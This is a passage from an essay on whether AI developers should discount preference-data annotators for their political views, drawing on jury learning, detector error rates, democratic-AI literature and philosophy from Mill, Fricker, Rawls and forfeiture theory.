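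These techniques find whatever divides people most in the data, which may be politics but could also be age or a taste for long answers, so the developer has to look at examples and decide what each side stands for. An annotator who rejects a group's repugnant views could still lose influence for agreeing with that group on most other questions. An ideology weight would also penalise dissenters deliberately, whereas reliability scores can do so by accident. The law may limit whether a company can infer people's political opinions at all.

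Inferring annotators' views from their ratings is also likely to be inaccurate. The correlation of −0.57 between racist beliefs and ratings of the prejudiced posts was among the strongest that Sap and colleagues found. If both scores followed a bell curve, a developer who used those ratings to guess whether each annotator was above or below the midpoint for racist beliefs would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ratings of more than five posts might improve the accuracy, but most comparisons in preference data reveal much less about politics than these posts did.

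### Allocating jury seats by politics

The toxicity classifier in *Jury Learning*, which models each annotator separately, already lets a designer set the influence of political groups, although it is not a reward model. It reaches a verdict on a comment as follows:

1. The designer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying traits such as gender, race or political affiliation. One option is six conservatives and six liberals.
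2. The software draws many juries that fit the description and predicts each juror's rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
3. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

Allocating jury seats among groups amounts to giving their members weights. If a group makes up a share s of the annotators and gets a share t of the seats, each member has on average t/s times the influence they would have in a randomly chosen jury. Suppose conservatives are 30% of the annotators and get one seat in twelve. Their weight is 0.083/0.3, or about 0.28, while everyone else's rises to about 1.31. A conservative then has about a fifth of the influence of any other annotator, close to the weight of 0.2 in the earlier examples.

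The ratings of people without seats can still affect the model's predictions about the jurors, because the model learns about each annotator partly from others who rate similarly. Giving people no seats therefore excludes them less completely than removing their ratings would.

A designer can also vary the jury's makeup by topic, for example by giving women more seats when a comment concerns women's rights. An ideology weight could also vary by topic, applying to comments about religion or voting but not cooking. That would avoid discounting unrelated judgements, but it would still discount everything a person said about the sensitive topics, including anything reasonable.

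The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment's average predicted rating is 1.5 among liberals and 0.7 among conservatives, and a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average is above 1. A jury of six liberals and six conservatives averages 1.1 and finds the comment toxic. Replacing one liberal with a conservative lowers the average to 1.03, which leaves the verdict unchanged, but replacing two lowers it to 0.97 and reverses the verdict. A developer considering an ideology weight could use this method to see which decisions depend on the weight.

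In a test of the idea, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, 16 of which the researchers could analyse. Compared with a standard classifier, the juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. The moderators gave non-white and non-binary jurors far more seats than their share of the original data. They kept the shares of liberals and conservatives about the same as in that data, even though the form let them change both. Sixteen people are too few to show what moderators in general want.

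The accuracy results are also evidence against weighting by group. Predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average when made without any information about the annotator. Adding the annotators' group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Politics was only one of the recorded group traits, which together accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. A weight for conservatives would treat them all alike, even though two conservatives can rate the same comment very differently.

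### How many people a detector would wrongly flag

Rare views are hard to detect without also flagging many people who don't hold them. If 50 of 1,000 contributors want to deny some other group equal rights, a detector that is right 90% of the time, both for these 50 and for the other 950, will correctly flag 45 people and wrongly flag 95. Of the 140 people it flags, 68% don't hold the view.

The share of wrongly flagged people falls as accuracy rises, but slowly at first:

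| Accuracy for both groups | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 285 | 89% |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 98% | 49 | 19 | 28% |

Even at 95% accuracy, half of the flagged people would be wrongly flagged. The 70% row is closest to the estimate above for guessing racist beliefs from five ratings. The share of wrongly flagged people would be smaller if the view were more common. With 200 illiberal contributors instead of 50, a 90% accurate detector would flag 180 of them and 80 others, so 31% of the flagged people would be wrongly flagged.

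The detector would probably tend to wrongly flag people whose answers resemble those of the illiberal group, such as religious traditionalists or defenders of unlimited free speech. It could therefore remove much of a lawful and fairly common outlook from the data, even though it was meant to remove a rare and repugnant one.

Suppose the developer gives all 140 flagged people a weight of 0.2. The illiberal contributors' share of total influence falls from 5% to about 1.6%, as the developer intended. But the weighting removes as much influence as 112 full-weight contributors would have, and 76 of that 112 comes from people who don't hold the view.

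The loss looks even greater when we count judgements instead of people. Say each contributor makes 100 judgements, and each illiberal contributor makes five objectionable ones, like the person in the earlier example. If nobody else makes any, 250 of the 100,000 judgements are objectionable. The weight removes the equivalent of 11,200 judgements, of which only 180 are objectionable, and leaves the equivalent of 70 objectionable ones.

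A more cautious developer could scale the discount to the probability that the flagged person holds the view. That probability is 32%, so the formula above gives each flagged person a weight of 0.74 instead of 0.2. This is fairer to the 95 people flagged wrongly, but it reduces the illiberal contributors' share only from 5% to 4%. The detector is so inaccurate that a weight low enough to reduce that share much further would also heavily discount the people it flagged wrongly.

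A defender of ideology weights could reply that equal weights aren't politically neutral either. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. For posts prejudiced against Black people, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call the test a pilot study. If the pattern is real, models can favour some outlooks without anyone choosing to weight them, and leaving the weights alone would leave that bias in place. But a developer could also respond by recruiting people whose views are missing or by checking the disputed judgements, without having to guess which contributors hold repugnant views.

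### Equal approval from each side

Stray proposes almost the opposite of an ideology weight. He argues that on a controversial question, an AI system should by default give the answer that every side approves of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. People judge whether the answer fairly includes their perspective among others, not whether they agree with it.

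Suppose a developer surveys two sides about three answers. The first wins approval from 95% of one side and 45% of the other, the second from 60% of each, and the third from 20% of each. Stray's rule selects the second. The Polis measure described earlier multiplies the two rates, so it would select the first, which scores about 0.43 (0.95 × 0.45) against 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) for the second. Stray's rule is therefore stricter about treating the sides equally, even if fewer people are satisfied overall.

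A developer couldn't survey both sides about every answer, so Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval and using its predictions to tune a language model, much as developers now use a reward model. He illustrates the idea with three answers about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, but he didn't survey anyone about them, so the example doesn't test the method.

He writes that "people are not their ideas" and bases fairness on the equal dignity of the people who hold competing views, so his case for including people with harmful opinions doesn't depend on their opinions having merit. He also argues on practical grounds that repugnant factions reflect real conflicts in society, and that shutting their members out of democratic processes could turn politics into a bare struggle for power.

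That practical argument is weaker for preference data than for elections. An annotator who loses influence over a chatbot can still vote, protest and publish, and may never learn that their ratings were given less weight. The argument becomes stronger if chatbots become a main source of political information, as Stray expects, because people on the excluded side would then have reason to distrust a source that everybody else relies on.

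Equal approval also doesn't weight each person equally. If the 50 illiberal contributors counted as one side and the other 950 as another, each member of the small side would affect their side's approval rate 19 times as much as a member of the large side would affect theirs. If the developer decided that 50 people were too few to count as a side, the 50 would have no separate say. Stray says choosing which groups are significant is perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal, and he thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five. Someone could also exploit the rule by making a fringe position look more popular than it is.

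People on a small side could also block every answer by approving of none, since the equal rate would then be zero. Approval might be low even without such tactics, because people in bitter disputes often see balanced reporting as biased against them. Stray accepts that the best available answer about Gaza might get only 20% approval from each side.

Stray's proposal allows developers to build moral commitments into AI systems, including a refusal to give racist answers or help with crimes. A developer could therefore train a chatbot never to endorse taking the vote away from a religious group, while still asking people who favour this whether the chatbot describes their position fairly. The proposal's rule applies only to controversial questions, so it doesn't settle how much those people's judgements about recipes and summaries should count.

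## What standing an annotator or user has

If a developer pays an annotator for 100 judgements and then gives the annotator a weight of 0.2, the annotator loses influence but keeps the full fee. Users who click thumbs-down for free have no fee to lose. So if giving these people less weight wrongs them, they must have a claim to something besides pay, such as having their judgements counted. Whether they have that claim depends partly on why the developer asked for their judgements.

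### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne describes three roles that annotators can play. In the first, extension, they answer as the designers would, because the designers don't have time to judge every case. In the second, evidence, they help the designers learn about the answer itself, such as whether it is accurate, or about the community, such as whether most people would find the answer offensive. In the third, authority, they help decide how the system should behave, as members of a group that represents the public. Coyne compares this group to a small legislature. Its judgements give the developer a reason to act because of who its members are, even if the developer thinks those judgements are mistaken.

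Suppose a careful annotator keeps disagreeing with everybody else. If the job is extension, the designers can overrule any judgement they dislike and remove the annotator for straying too far from their views. If the job is to supply evidence about facts, disagreement may be a sign of error, and Coyne thinks agreement between annotators is a suitable check. (A lone expert among amateurs would fail that check, though.)

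If annotators are providing evidence about the community, removing dissenters distorts the measurement. Suppose 20 of 100 representative annotators find a joke offensive. If the developer removes ten of them for disagreeing with the majority, the estimated share of people who find it offensive falls from 20% to 11%. If annotators instead have authority, disagreement is normal in a representative group. Coyne says it makes little sense to treat annotators as stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with each other or with the designers.

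Coyne also argues that extension and authority can't be combined in one pipeline. Representatives of the public have authority only if they are independent of the designers. A developer who picks annotators for agreement, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate removes that independence. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

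Many annotators don't know which role they have. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this leaves open whose idea of harm they should use. One annotator might apply what they take to be company policy, and another might follow their own conscience. A reliability score would then penalise one of them for understanding the job differently.

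### Standing on some tasks and not others

Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different kinds of questions. The last column of the table below applies his account to a careful annotator who disagrees with the other annotators.

| Question | Annotator's role | Effect of removing the dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with some evidence about customers' tastes | None that the dissenter can complain about |
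| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Improves the data if the dissenter is wrong |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about the community | Makes the community look more united than it is |
| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Makes the group less representative |

In the election example, Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot states who won or declines to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne considers whether to state it a question of democratic legitimacy.

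Under this division, the contributor with 95 ordinary judgements and five objectionable ones awkwardly has the strongest claim to be counted on the objectionable five, because those are political. If the other 95 are mostly about style, the contributor has little standing on them, and a developer who ignored them would waste good data but would not wrong anyone.

However, Coyne thinks annotators who decide what counts as harmful must still offer a reasonable view of harm. A developer could decide that no reasonable view allows taking the vote away from a religious group, set aside those five judgements, and still count the same person's judgements on whether a chatbot should discuss elections. Content exclusion can therefore respect a contributor's authority on other political questions, while a low person weight reduces it on every question.

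### Reasons to deny that contributors have standing

Coyne accepts that a company developing a chatbot has property rights, a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in its own speech. He thinks these favour extension, especially on style and helpfulness. He also sees an advantage in leaving responsibility with the company, because sharing decisions with annotators may make it unclear who is to blame for a harmful answer.

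Being paid doesn't rule out annotators having authority, though employees don't usually get a say in what their employer makes. Coyne points out that governments set up independent agencies and even let some of them supervise the government. A developer could give annotators a similar role, and the wording of the task can show whether it has. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" treats annotators as an extension of the developer, while addressing them as representatives of the community suggests they have authority.

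A single annotator represents nobody else, and Coyne agrees that being an annotator does not in itself give someone authority. He thinks a group has authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to give it that role. A pool of contractors chosen for their skills meets neither condition. Even in a representative group, the claim to authority may belong less to each member than to the people that member represents. If 1,000 people represent 50 million adults, each represents about 50,000. Giving one member a weight of 0.2 therefore also reduces the say of people with similar views who weren't selected.

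Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button were never offered a vote, and counting their clicks doesn't make them votes. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that writers often mistake RLHF for a failed attempt at democracy. RLHF is a technique for putting values into a system. It leaves open who should choose those values, and either experts or the public could supply the judgements.

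Another reason for caution is that annotators have power over other people. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare them with judges, who also have to apply broad, conflicting principles. Legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, but a trained model can repeat an annotator's choice across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators in two safety datasets often used their discretion arbitrarily. That is a good reason to check annotators' work, but it doesn't support person weights in particular. A bad choice can be corrected without giving less weight to the annotator's other choices, just as an appeal court can overturn one ruling without discounting the judge's others.

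### Where a claim to be counted could come from

The simplest source of standing is what the developer itself has said. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, quotes OpenAI as writing that letting users and affected people influence the rules of systems like ChatGPT is one way to avoid undue concentration of power. People whom a company consults on those terms can reasonably expect it to count what they say.

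How much this promises is debatable. A forum post, *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, objects that grantees in an OpenAI programme for democratic input could only advise, while the lab kept the power to decide. Still, people who give advice can expect the company to consider it before rejecting it. Secretly giving their advice a weight of 0.2 breaks that expectation, even if nobody promised them a vote.

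Companies also rely on a sample's representativeness when they describe the results. A developer that secretly gives some participants less weight and then reports that the public prefers one answer misleads readers. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution and warns that it can appear to shift responsibility for harm to the public while the developer keeps control.

A second possible source is the effect of AI on people's lives. Steingrüber and Baum start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values, so a developer can't prove that the values they have chosen are correct. Imposing those values on others then needs some other justification, and giving everyone affected a say might provide it. They think the best version of this argument is about preventing illegitimate coercion. It succeeds only if:

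- an AI system's values can really coerce its users
- that coercion would be illegitimate without further justification
- a democratic procedure could justify it
- leaving the decision to experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion

The first condition is hard for a chatbot to meet if people can easily switch to another. It would be easier to meet if a few systems became unavoidable, and Steingrüber and Baum suggest safeguards against AI monopolies. The argument also gives annotators no special standing, since someone who rates answers for a product they never use has no more claim under it than anyone else the product affects.

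Annotators help make the product, which could give them a different kind of claim. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) argues that society produces data together and should own and manage it collectively. If so, annotators and users have a share in decisions about the data. But shared ownership doesn't settle how much weight each person's judgments should get. If influence grew with the amount of work, the fastest annotators would have the most say on political questions.

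Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that listening to the people a system affects is part of treating them as equals, even if it doesn't improve the result. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people consider it fairer, but letting them try out and discuss other divisions did, even though 80% of the groups kept the original division. The participants may have valued being heard, but Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may instead have seen that the original division was best.

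They add that decision-makers must take people seriously and not merely let them speak. A secret low weight could leave contributors feeling heard while their judgements hardly count. A developer therefore couldn't defend the weight by showing that contributors were satisfied.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing" AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He objects that participation:

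- answers no real demand for legitimacy
- duplicates what existing institutions do
- uses resources in ways that lead to injustice
- creates moral problems through popular oversights
- is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it

He would prefer to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making.

The first objection matters most for standing. As summarized in *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), Himmelreich argues that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or a shared system of cooperation could provide one, but Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. In his view, a court that buys software was already coercive, and any pervasive effects an algorithm seems to have come from the social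 structures around it.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. They also argue that nobody can separate a system's effects from society's, since a designer's definition of "fair" changes how an institution treats people. They don't contest the point about cooperation.

Their reply works better for courts than for chatbots. Being unable to avoid a technology is also a weaker kind of coercion than being forced to pay taxes. We can't avoid electricity either, but few people conclude that every customer needs a say in how the grid is designed. Laws and regulators might be enough. Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves want to involve only representative groups, not everyone.

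Even if Himmelreich is right, his argument gives little support to weighting people by ideology. He objects to asking more people, but weights apply to people who have already answered. Counting their answers in full takes no extra work, while finding out their politics does. His concern that the public can overlook things is more relevant, because it gives developers a reason to check what a crowd recommends before training on it, which they can do without knowing anyone's politics.

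### Mill's extra votes and Estlund's objection

Even if contributors have standing, they might not all deserve equal weight. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that almost every adult should have a vote but that better-educated people should have several. He suggested using occupation as a rough guide to education and letting poorer people also qualify by examination. In an essay two years earlier, he had proposed one vote for an unskilled labourer and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. The labourer would have about a fifth of the lawyer's influence, like an annotator given a weight of 0.2 when others have a weight of 1.

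Mill thought that denying someone any say was an insult, because it treated them as a nobody, but that giving others a larger say was not necessarily one. By that reasoning, giving an annotator a weight of 0.2 would differ in kind from giving them a weight of zero. But his argument depends on conditions that would be hard to meet when weighting people by ideology.

First, Mill proposed extra votes for ability, not for having the right opinions. A developer would need to show that people with repugnant politics are worse at judging summaries, and the studies of political differences in ratings offer no evidence of that. Mill also wanted a limit, so that educated voters could never use their extra votes to overrule everyone else. The reliability weights described earlier have no such limit, since one highly rated annotator can outvote five others. Finally, he thought that people with less say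 must be able to understand the reasons and see that they are just. A secret weight fails this test even if it is accurate, because people can't judge the reasons for a weight they have never heard of.

A small group of better judges can make worse decisions than a large group of ordinary ones. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as more people vote. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority verdict about 92% of the time. Eleven ordinary people who are each right 60% of the time reach it about 75% of the time, but 101 of them reach it about 98% of the time. A developer who keeps only the experts can therefore lose accuracy. Steingrüber and Baum warn that voters rarely judge independently, that experts could also vote in larger numbers, and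 that the theorem assumes a correct answer, which many questions about values may not have.

Estlund's objection to Mill, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that knowing more about politics doesn't entitle anyone to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people do know more, but argues that power over others needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. A view is not qualified if it is too unreasonable to have a veto. Reasonable people would disagree about who the wise are, so no ranking could pass this test, whereas equal votes don't need a ranking.

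He also argues that educated voters might share biases that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. Similarly, the more consistent annotators in the PluriHarms data gave stricter harm ratings.

Estlund's test might let a developer deny a veto over the weighting to people who want to take away others' votes, on the grounds that their view isn't qualified. But the test would still protect the religious traditionalists and defenders of free speech whom a detector flags by mistake, because they could reasonably reject a rule that treats them like the people it was meant to catch. The developer would also have to explain to everyone else why a person's view on voting rights makes their judgement of recipes worth less.

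Estlund, however, is writing about political authority and coercion. His objection applies to a chatbot company only if the company has comparable power, and Himmelreich and his critics disagree about whether it does. The objection doesn't apply where annotators merely extend the designers' judgement. The basic test is whether people could accept the justification for the weight, even if they have never heard it, so keeping the weight secret doesn't change the result. But secrecy does prevent people who can't accept the justification from saying so.

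### Fricker on being believed less

Annotators who supply evidence can be wronged in a different way. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes someone less because of prejudice. One of her examples is a police officer who doesn't believe someone because they are Black. This wrongs the speaker as a person with knowledge to share, even if they have no right to decide the outcome.

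Fricker reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for credibility judgements distorted by prejudice, which resists evidence to the contrary, so an innocent mistake doesn't count. A reliability score can be badly wrong without reflecting prejudice if the developer calculates it from the annotator's record and is willing to correct it. Giving someone's recipe ratings less weight because of their ideology is closer to prejudice, since the developer has no evidence that the person judges recipes badly. Discounting the same person's ratings of posts about a group they despise is easier to defend, since Sap and colleagues found that racist beliefs predicted lower ratings of racism in such posts.

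People who were wrongly flagged are a harder case, and in the earlier example they outnumbered those flagged correctly. A developer who made that error unknowingly might be innocent, but one who knew the error rate and kept the reduced weights would have less of an excuse.

Of the three philosophical arguments, Fricker's applies most directly to secretly giving someone less weight, because disbelief can wrong a speaker who doesn't know about it. The police officer wrongs the person even if he nods politely while ignoring everything they say. Secrecy can make the wrong worse, since someone who notices the doubt can at least offer more evidence.

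Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, use Fricker's idea to ask how well a preference model represents each user. They calculate the model's error for each person and measure how unequal those errors are. Suppose the model mispredicts 20% of choices for each of nine users and 60% for a tenth. The average error is 24%, but the gap between the best- and worst-served users is 40 percentage points.

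A developer who wanted to close that gap would try to learn more from the tenth user, whereas a reliability score based on agreement would give that user less weight. But neither the measure nor the score can distinguish a person with unusual views from one who clicks at random. Gowaikar and colleagues also note that several prominent preference datasets don't record who made each judgement, so nobody can calculate these gaps for those datasets.

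### The choice of whose values to count

Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "standing" in a slightly different sense. He studies proposals to give AI systems the combined values of society, and he points out that society has no single set of combined values. The result depends on three choices:

- Standing: whose values count?
- Measurement: how does the designer find out what those people value?
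- Aggregation: how does the designer combine the answers?

In these terms, a person with a weight of zero has no standing, while a weight of 0.2 leaves them in and changes how their preferences are aggregated. The distinction resembles Mill's, but it matters less as the weight approaches zero, since a contributor weighted at 0.02 formally has standing but almost no effect. Because designers grant standing in Baum's sense, lacking it doesn't show whether a person had a claim to be included.

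Baum argues that designers can't justify these choices by appealing to society's values, because somebody has to make the choices before anyone can calculate those values. Suppose a developer asks 100 contributors whether to give a certain group a weight of 0.2. The group's 45 members object and the other 55 contributors approve, so approval is 55% with equal weights. If the developer applies the proposed weight before counting, approval rises to 86%. If the developer instead gives the other 55 people a weight of 0.2, approval falls to about 20%. The contributors' vote can't settle the question, because the result depends on the weights used to count it.

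Baum lists giving standing only to one's allies as a way of manipulating the result. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the person acting prefers. That includes teaching people ethics, so weighting contributors by ideology isn't necessarily wrong just because it counts as manipulation. But he argues that the standard for telling good manipulation from bad can't come from the combined values. A developer who weights contributors by ideology therefore has to defend this as their own moral decision and can't attribute it to the contributors.

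## Whether a discount for ideology is a forfeiture of standing

A developer might defend giving people less weight for their ideology by arguing that they have forfeited their claim to be counted, meaning they lost it through their own wrongdoing. On this view, someone who wants to take away other people's votes has given up their own claim. Philosophers have studied the related questions of whether hateful preferences should count when a society adds up what people want, and what someone has to do to lose a right.

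### Leaving out the preference and keeping the person

Utilitarians judge a policy by how well it satisfies everybody's preferences in total, so hateful preferences are an old problem for them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a country where most people are so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing it exists upsets them. If their distress counts like any other, the total could favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering this caused. Chang answers that the desire needn't be unusually intense if enough people share it.

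The economist John Harsanyi, also a utilitarian, dealt with the problem in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* by excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that our duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt somebody else. In his view, a person who has such preferences still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality" (in the wording of the 1982 reprint that Chang quotes), and only the hostile part has no claim to a hearing.

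Goodin expresses the same idea as forfeiture in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, where he writes that some preferences are "so awfully perverse as to forfeit any right to our respect". The preference loses respect, but its holder still takes part in the decision. In a note on Harsanyi, Goodin adds that everyone's preferences count, though not necessarily all of each person's preferences.

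Goodin distinguishes between output filters, which block certain results whatever people want, and input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the count. A rule that a chatbot must never argue for taking the vote away from a religious group is an output filter, while content exclusion is an input filter. Goodin prefers input filters because a society that counts degrading preferences disrespects the people they target, even if it later blocks the result. A developer would therefore have a reason to leave out the five objectionable judgements from the earlier example, even if later safety training would cancel their effect.

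He suggests a similar rule for parliaments, which could ban racist arguments from their debates while leaving members free to vote as they like.

People also filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites research on village meetings in Thailand, where people often voted differently from how they had said they would and gave more importance to the community's interests as the discussion went on. Annotators working alone have no such discussion, but a developer could include one in a public consultation. This would solve only part of the problem, since Goodin expects some people to be malevolent on principle and to stay that way.

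### Why discounting is not a weaker form of exclusion

In discussing the Nazi example, Chang says that a liberal theory has to exclude hateful preferences completely, because if they were only discounted, a large enough number of Nazis would still justify genocide. This suggests that a person weight of 0.2 is not a compromise between counting such preferences and excluding them.

Suppose that persecuting one person would give each supporter 1 unit of satisfaction and take 1,000 units from the victim. If the supporters' satisfaction counts at full weight, their weighted gain exceeds the victim's loss once there are more than 1,000 of them. At a weight of 0.2, that requires more than 5,000 supporters. Only a weight of zero rules out the persecution no matter how many people support it.

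The same arithmetic applies when annotators vote on a pair of answers. If six people with a weight of 0.2 each prefer the answer that argues for taking away a religious group's right to vote, they outvote one person with full weight who prefers the other answer. An ideology weight would therefore work worst in a pool where the repugnant view is common. A weight of zero would keep the view out, but it would also discard everything else these people said.

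Harsanyi and Chang discuss which desires a society should satisfy, but many judgements in preference data are closer to expert opinions. An annotator who says that one recipe is clearer, for example, isn't asking anyone to satisfy a desire. The argument for exclusion therefore applies most directly to judgements about how a chatbot should treat people.

### Which judgements a content rule would exclude

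The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that only personal preferences, about what we want for ourselves, should count, and not external preferences, about what other people should have. Chang examines this broad rule in detail. A white applicant might want a law school to reject Black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences would make people's chances depend partly on how much others respect them. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring people's external preferences undercounts those people, which also fails to treat them as equals.

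Dworkin's rule, which excludes preferences about what other people should get, would remove far too much preference data. Annotators express such a preference when they judge what a chatbot should tell people about elections. The rule would therefore exclude judgements in favour of religious freedom as well as judgements against it.

The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested a narrower rule that excludes external preferences only if they deny people's equal worth. It would exclude the five objectionable judgements. But another scholar, Larry Alexander, points out that someone can think it immoral for women to do certain jobs without believing that women are worth less than men. Alexander considers that preference immoral too, yet it would still count under Baker's rule.

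Chang would exclude external preferences but keep people's preferences about their own lives, even when these come from a moral outlook. For example, Chang would count a user's preference not to see sexual content, but not the same user's wish that the chatbot refuse such content to everyone.

A developer who writes a content rule will get some of these difficult decisions wrong. Each mistake affects only one of a contributor's judgements, or perhaps one type of judgement. If the developer uses the same rule to decide whose person weight to lower, a mistake reduces the influence of everything that contributor says.

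### Rawls and Quong on intolerant people

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book, asks how a free society should treat a religious sect that would deny freedom to others. He thinks such a sect has no right to complain if others restrict its freedom, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. Even so, others may restrict the sect only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and free institutions are in danger. (SuperSummary's *A Theory of Justice*, a study guide, quotes part of the passage.)

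The same distinction applies to annotators. A contributor who would take the vote away from a religious group may have no standing to complain about a weight of 0.2, but this doesn't give the developer a good reason to impose it. Fifty such people in a pool of 1,000 are unlikely to endanger free institutions by rating chatbot answers. People whom a detector flags by mistake can complain, because they accept equal liberty for everyone.

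Rawls also treats a restriction on everyone differently from one that gives some people less than others. According to *Rawls on liberty* (2006), a Pomona College course handout, his example of a restriction on everyone is a bill of rights, which puts some matters beyond the reach of any majority. An unequal liberty must be acceptable to the people who have less of it. Content exclusion is more like the bill of rights, since it removes a certain kind of judgement whoever makes it. An ideology weight is an unequal restriction, because two people who make identical judgements about a recipe can have different influence.

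Jonathan Quong, who wrote *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004), gives the intolerant less protection. In this debate, unreasonable citizens are people who reject fair cooperation among free and equal persons. In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong says neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing, because the aim of the march conflicts with fair cooperation. This reason applies whether or not the march is dangerous.

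However, Quong's reason applies to an activity, not to everything a person does. A neo-Nazi who marches for better bus services isn't claiming that anyone lacks equal standing. Similarly, the contributor in the earlier example would have no claim to have the five objectionable judgements counted, but would keep any claim they had to have the other 95 counted. Quong's argument would make content exclusion easier to justify than Rawls's does, but it gives no reason for a person weight.

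### What it takes to forfeit a right

Philosophers have developed the idea of forfeiture mainly to justify punishment. Locking someone up would normally violate their right to liberty, so a defense of prison has to explain why it doesn't. Christopher Heath Wellman offered an explanation in a 2012 article and later in a book. According to Literal's *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment*, a summary of the book, he argues that punishment is permissible only if wrongdoers have forfeited their right against it by culpably violating other people's rights, or at least trying to.

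Bell and Wellman, in *Rights Forfeiture theory*, add that deterrence can explain the benefit of punishment, but not why punishment doesn't violate the wrongdoer's rights. The argument for ideology weights has the same gap. A developer might discount someone's preferences to build a better chatbot, but the discount could still wrong that person.

Rosebury (2015), a critic, sets out the theory in its simplest form: if you harm someone without a good enough reason, you lose your moral defence against similar treatment to a similar extent. Together with Wellman's account, this suggests six conditions for calling a loss of standing a forfeiture:

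- Wrongful act: the person violated somebody's rights or tried to.
- Fault: they were to blame for it.
- Link: the claim they lose is related to the wrong they did.
- Proportion: the loss is no greater than the wrong deserves.
- Limited duration: they can get the claim back.
- Authority: whoever declares the loss has the right to do so.

The fifth condition follows from the fourth, because a proportionate punishment for most wrongs has to end. Theorists disagree most about the sixth. Wellman thinks anyone may punish a wrongdoer, including people whose rights the wrongdoer did not violate, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. *The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment* (2023) instead holds that wrongdoers keep their claim against being punished but lose their protection against having that claim removed, and that the people whose rights they violated gain the authority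 to remove it.

Forfeiture theory itself is controversial, and the reviewer of Wellman's book considers why wrongdoing should make anyone lose a right at all to be a crucial question. A developer who appeals to forfeiture would therefore have to defend the theory as well as show that its conditions are met.

### A careless rater, a saboteur and a sincere extremist

The table applies the six conditions to three contributors. The first clicks at random. The second takes part in a coordinated campaign to corrupt a chatbot's feedback with false ratings. The third rates carefully and honestly but wants to deny some people equal rights.

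| Condition | Random clicker | Campaign member | Sincere rater with illiberal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful act | Yes, if paid to judge carefully | Yes | No |
| Fault | Usually | Yes, if they knew the aim | None for answering honestly |
| Link to the lost claim | Close | Close | Weak for political judgements, none for recipes |
| Proportionate loss | Careless work, and new tasks for a time | All feedback from the period of the campaign, and a suspension | None, because there was no wrong |
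| Duration | Until a new check shows care | A fixed period | Until they change their mind, or pretend to |
| Authority to declare the loss | The developer | The developer | Disputed |

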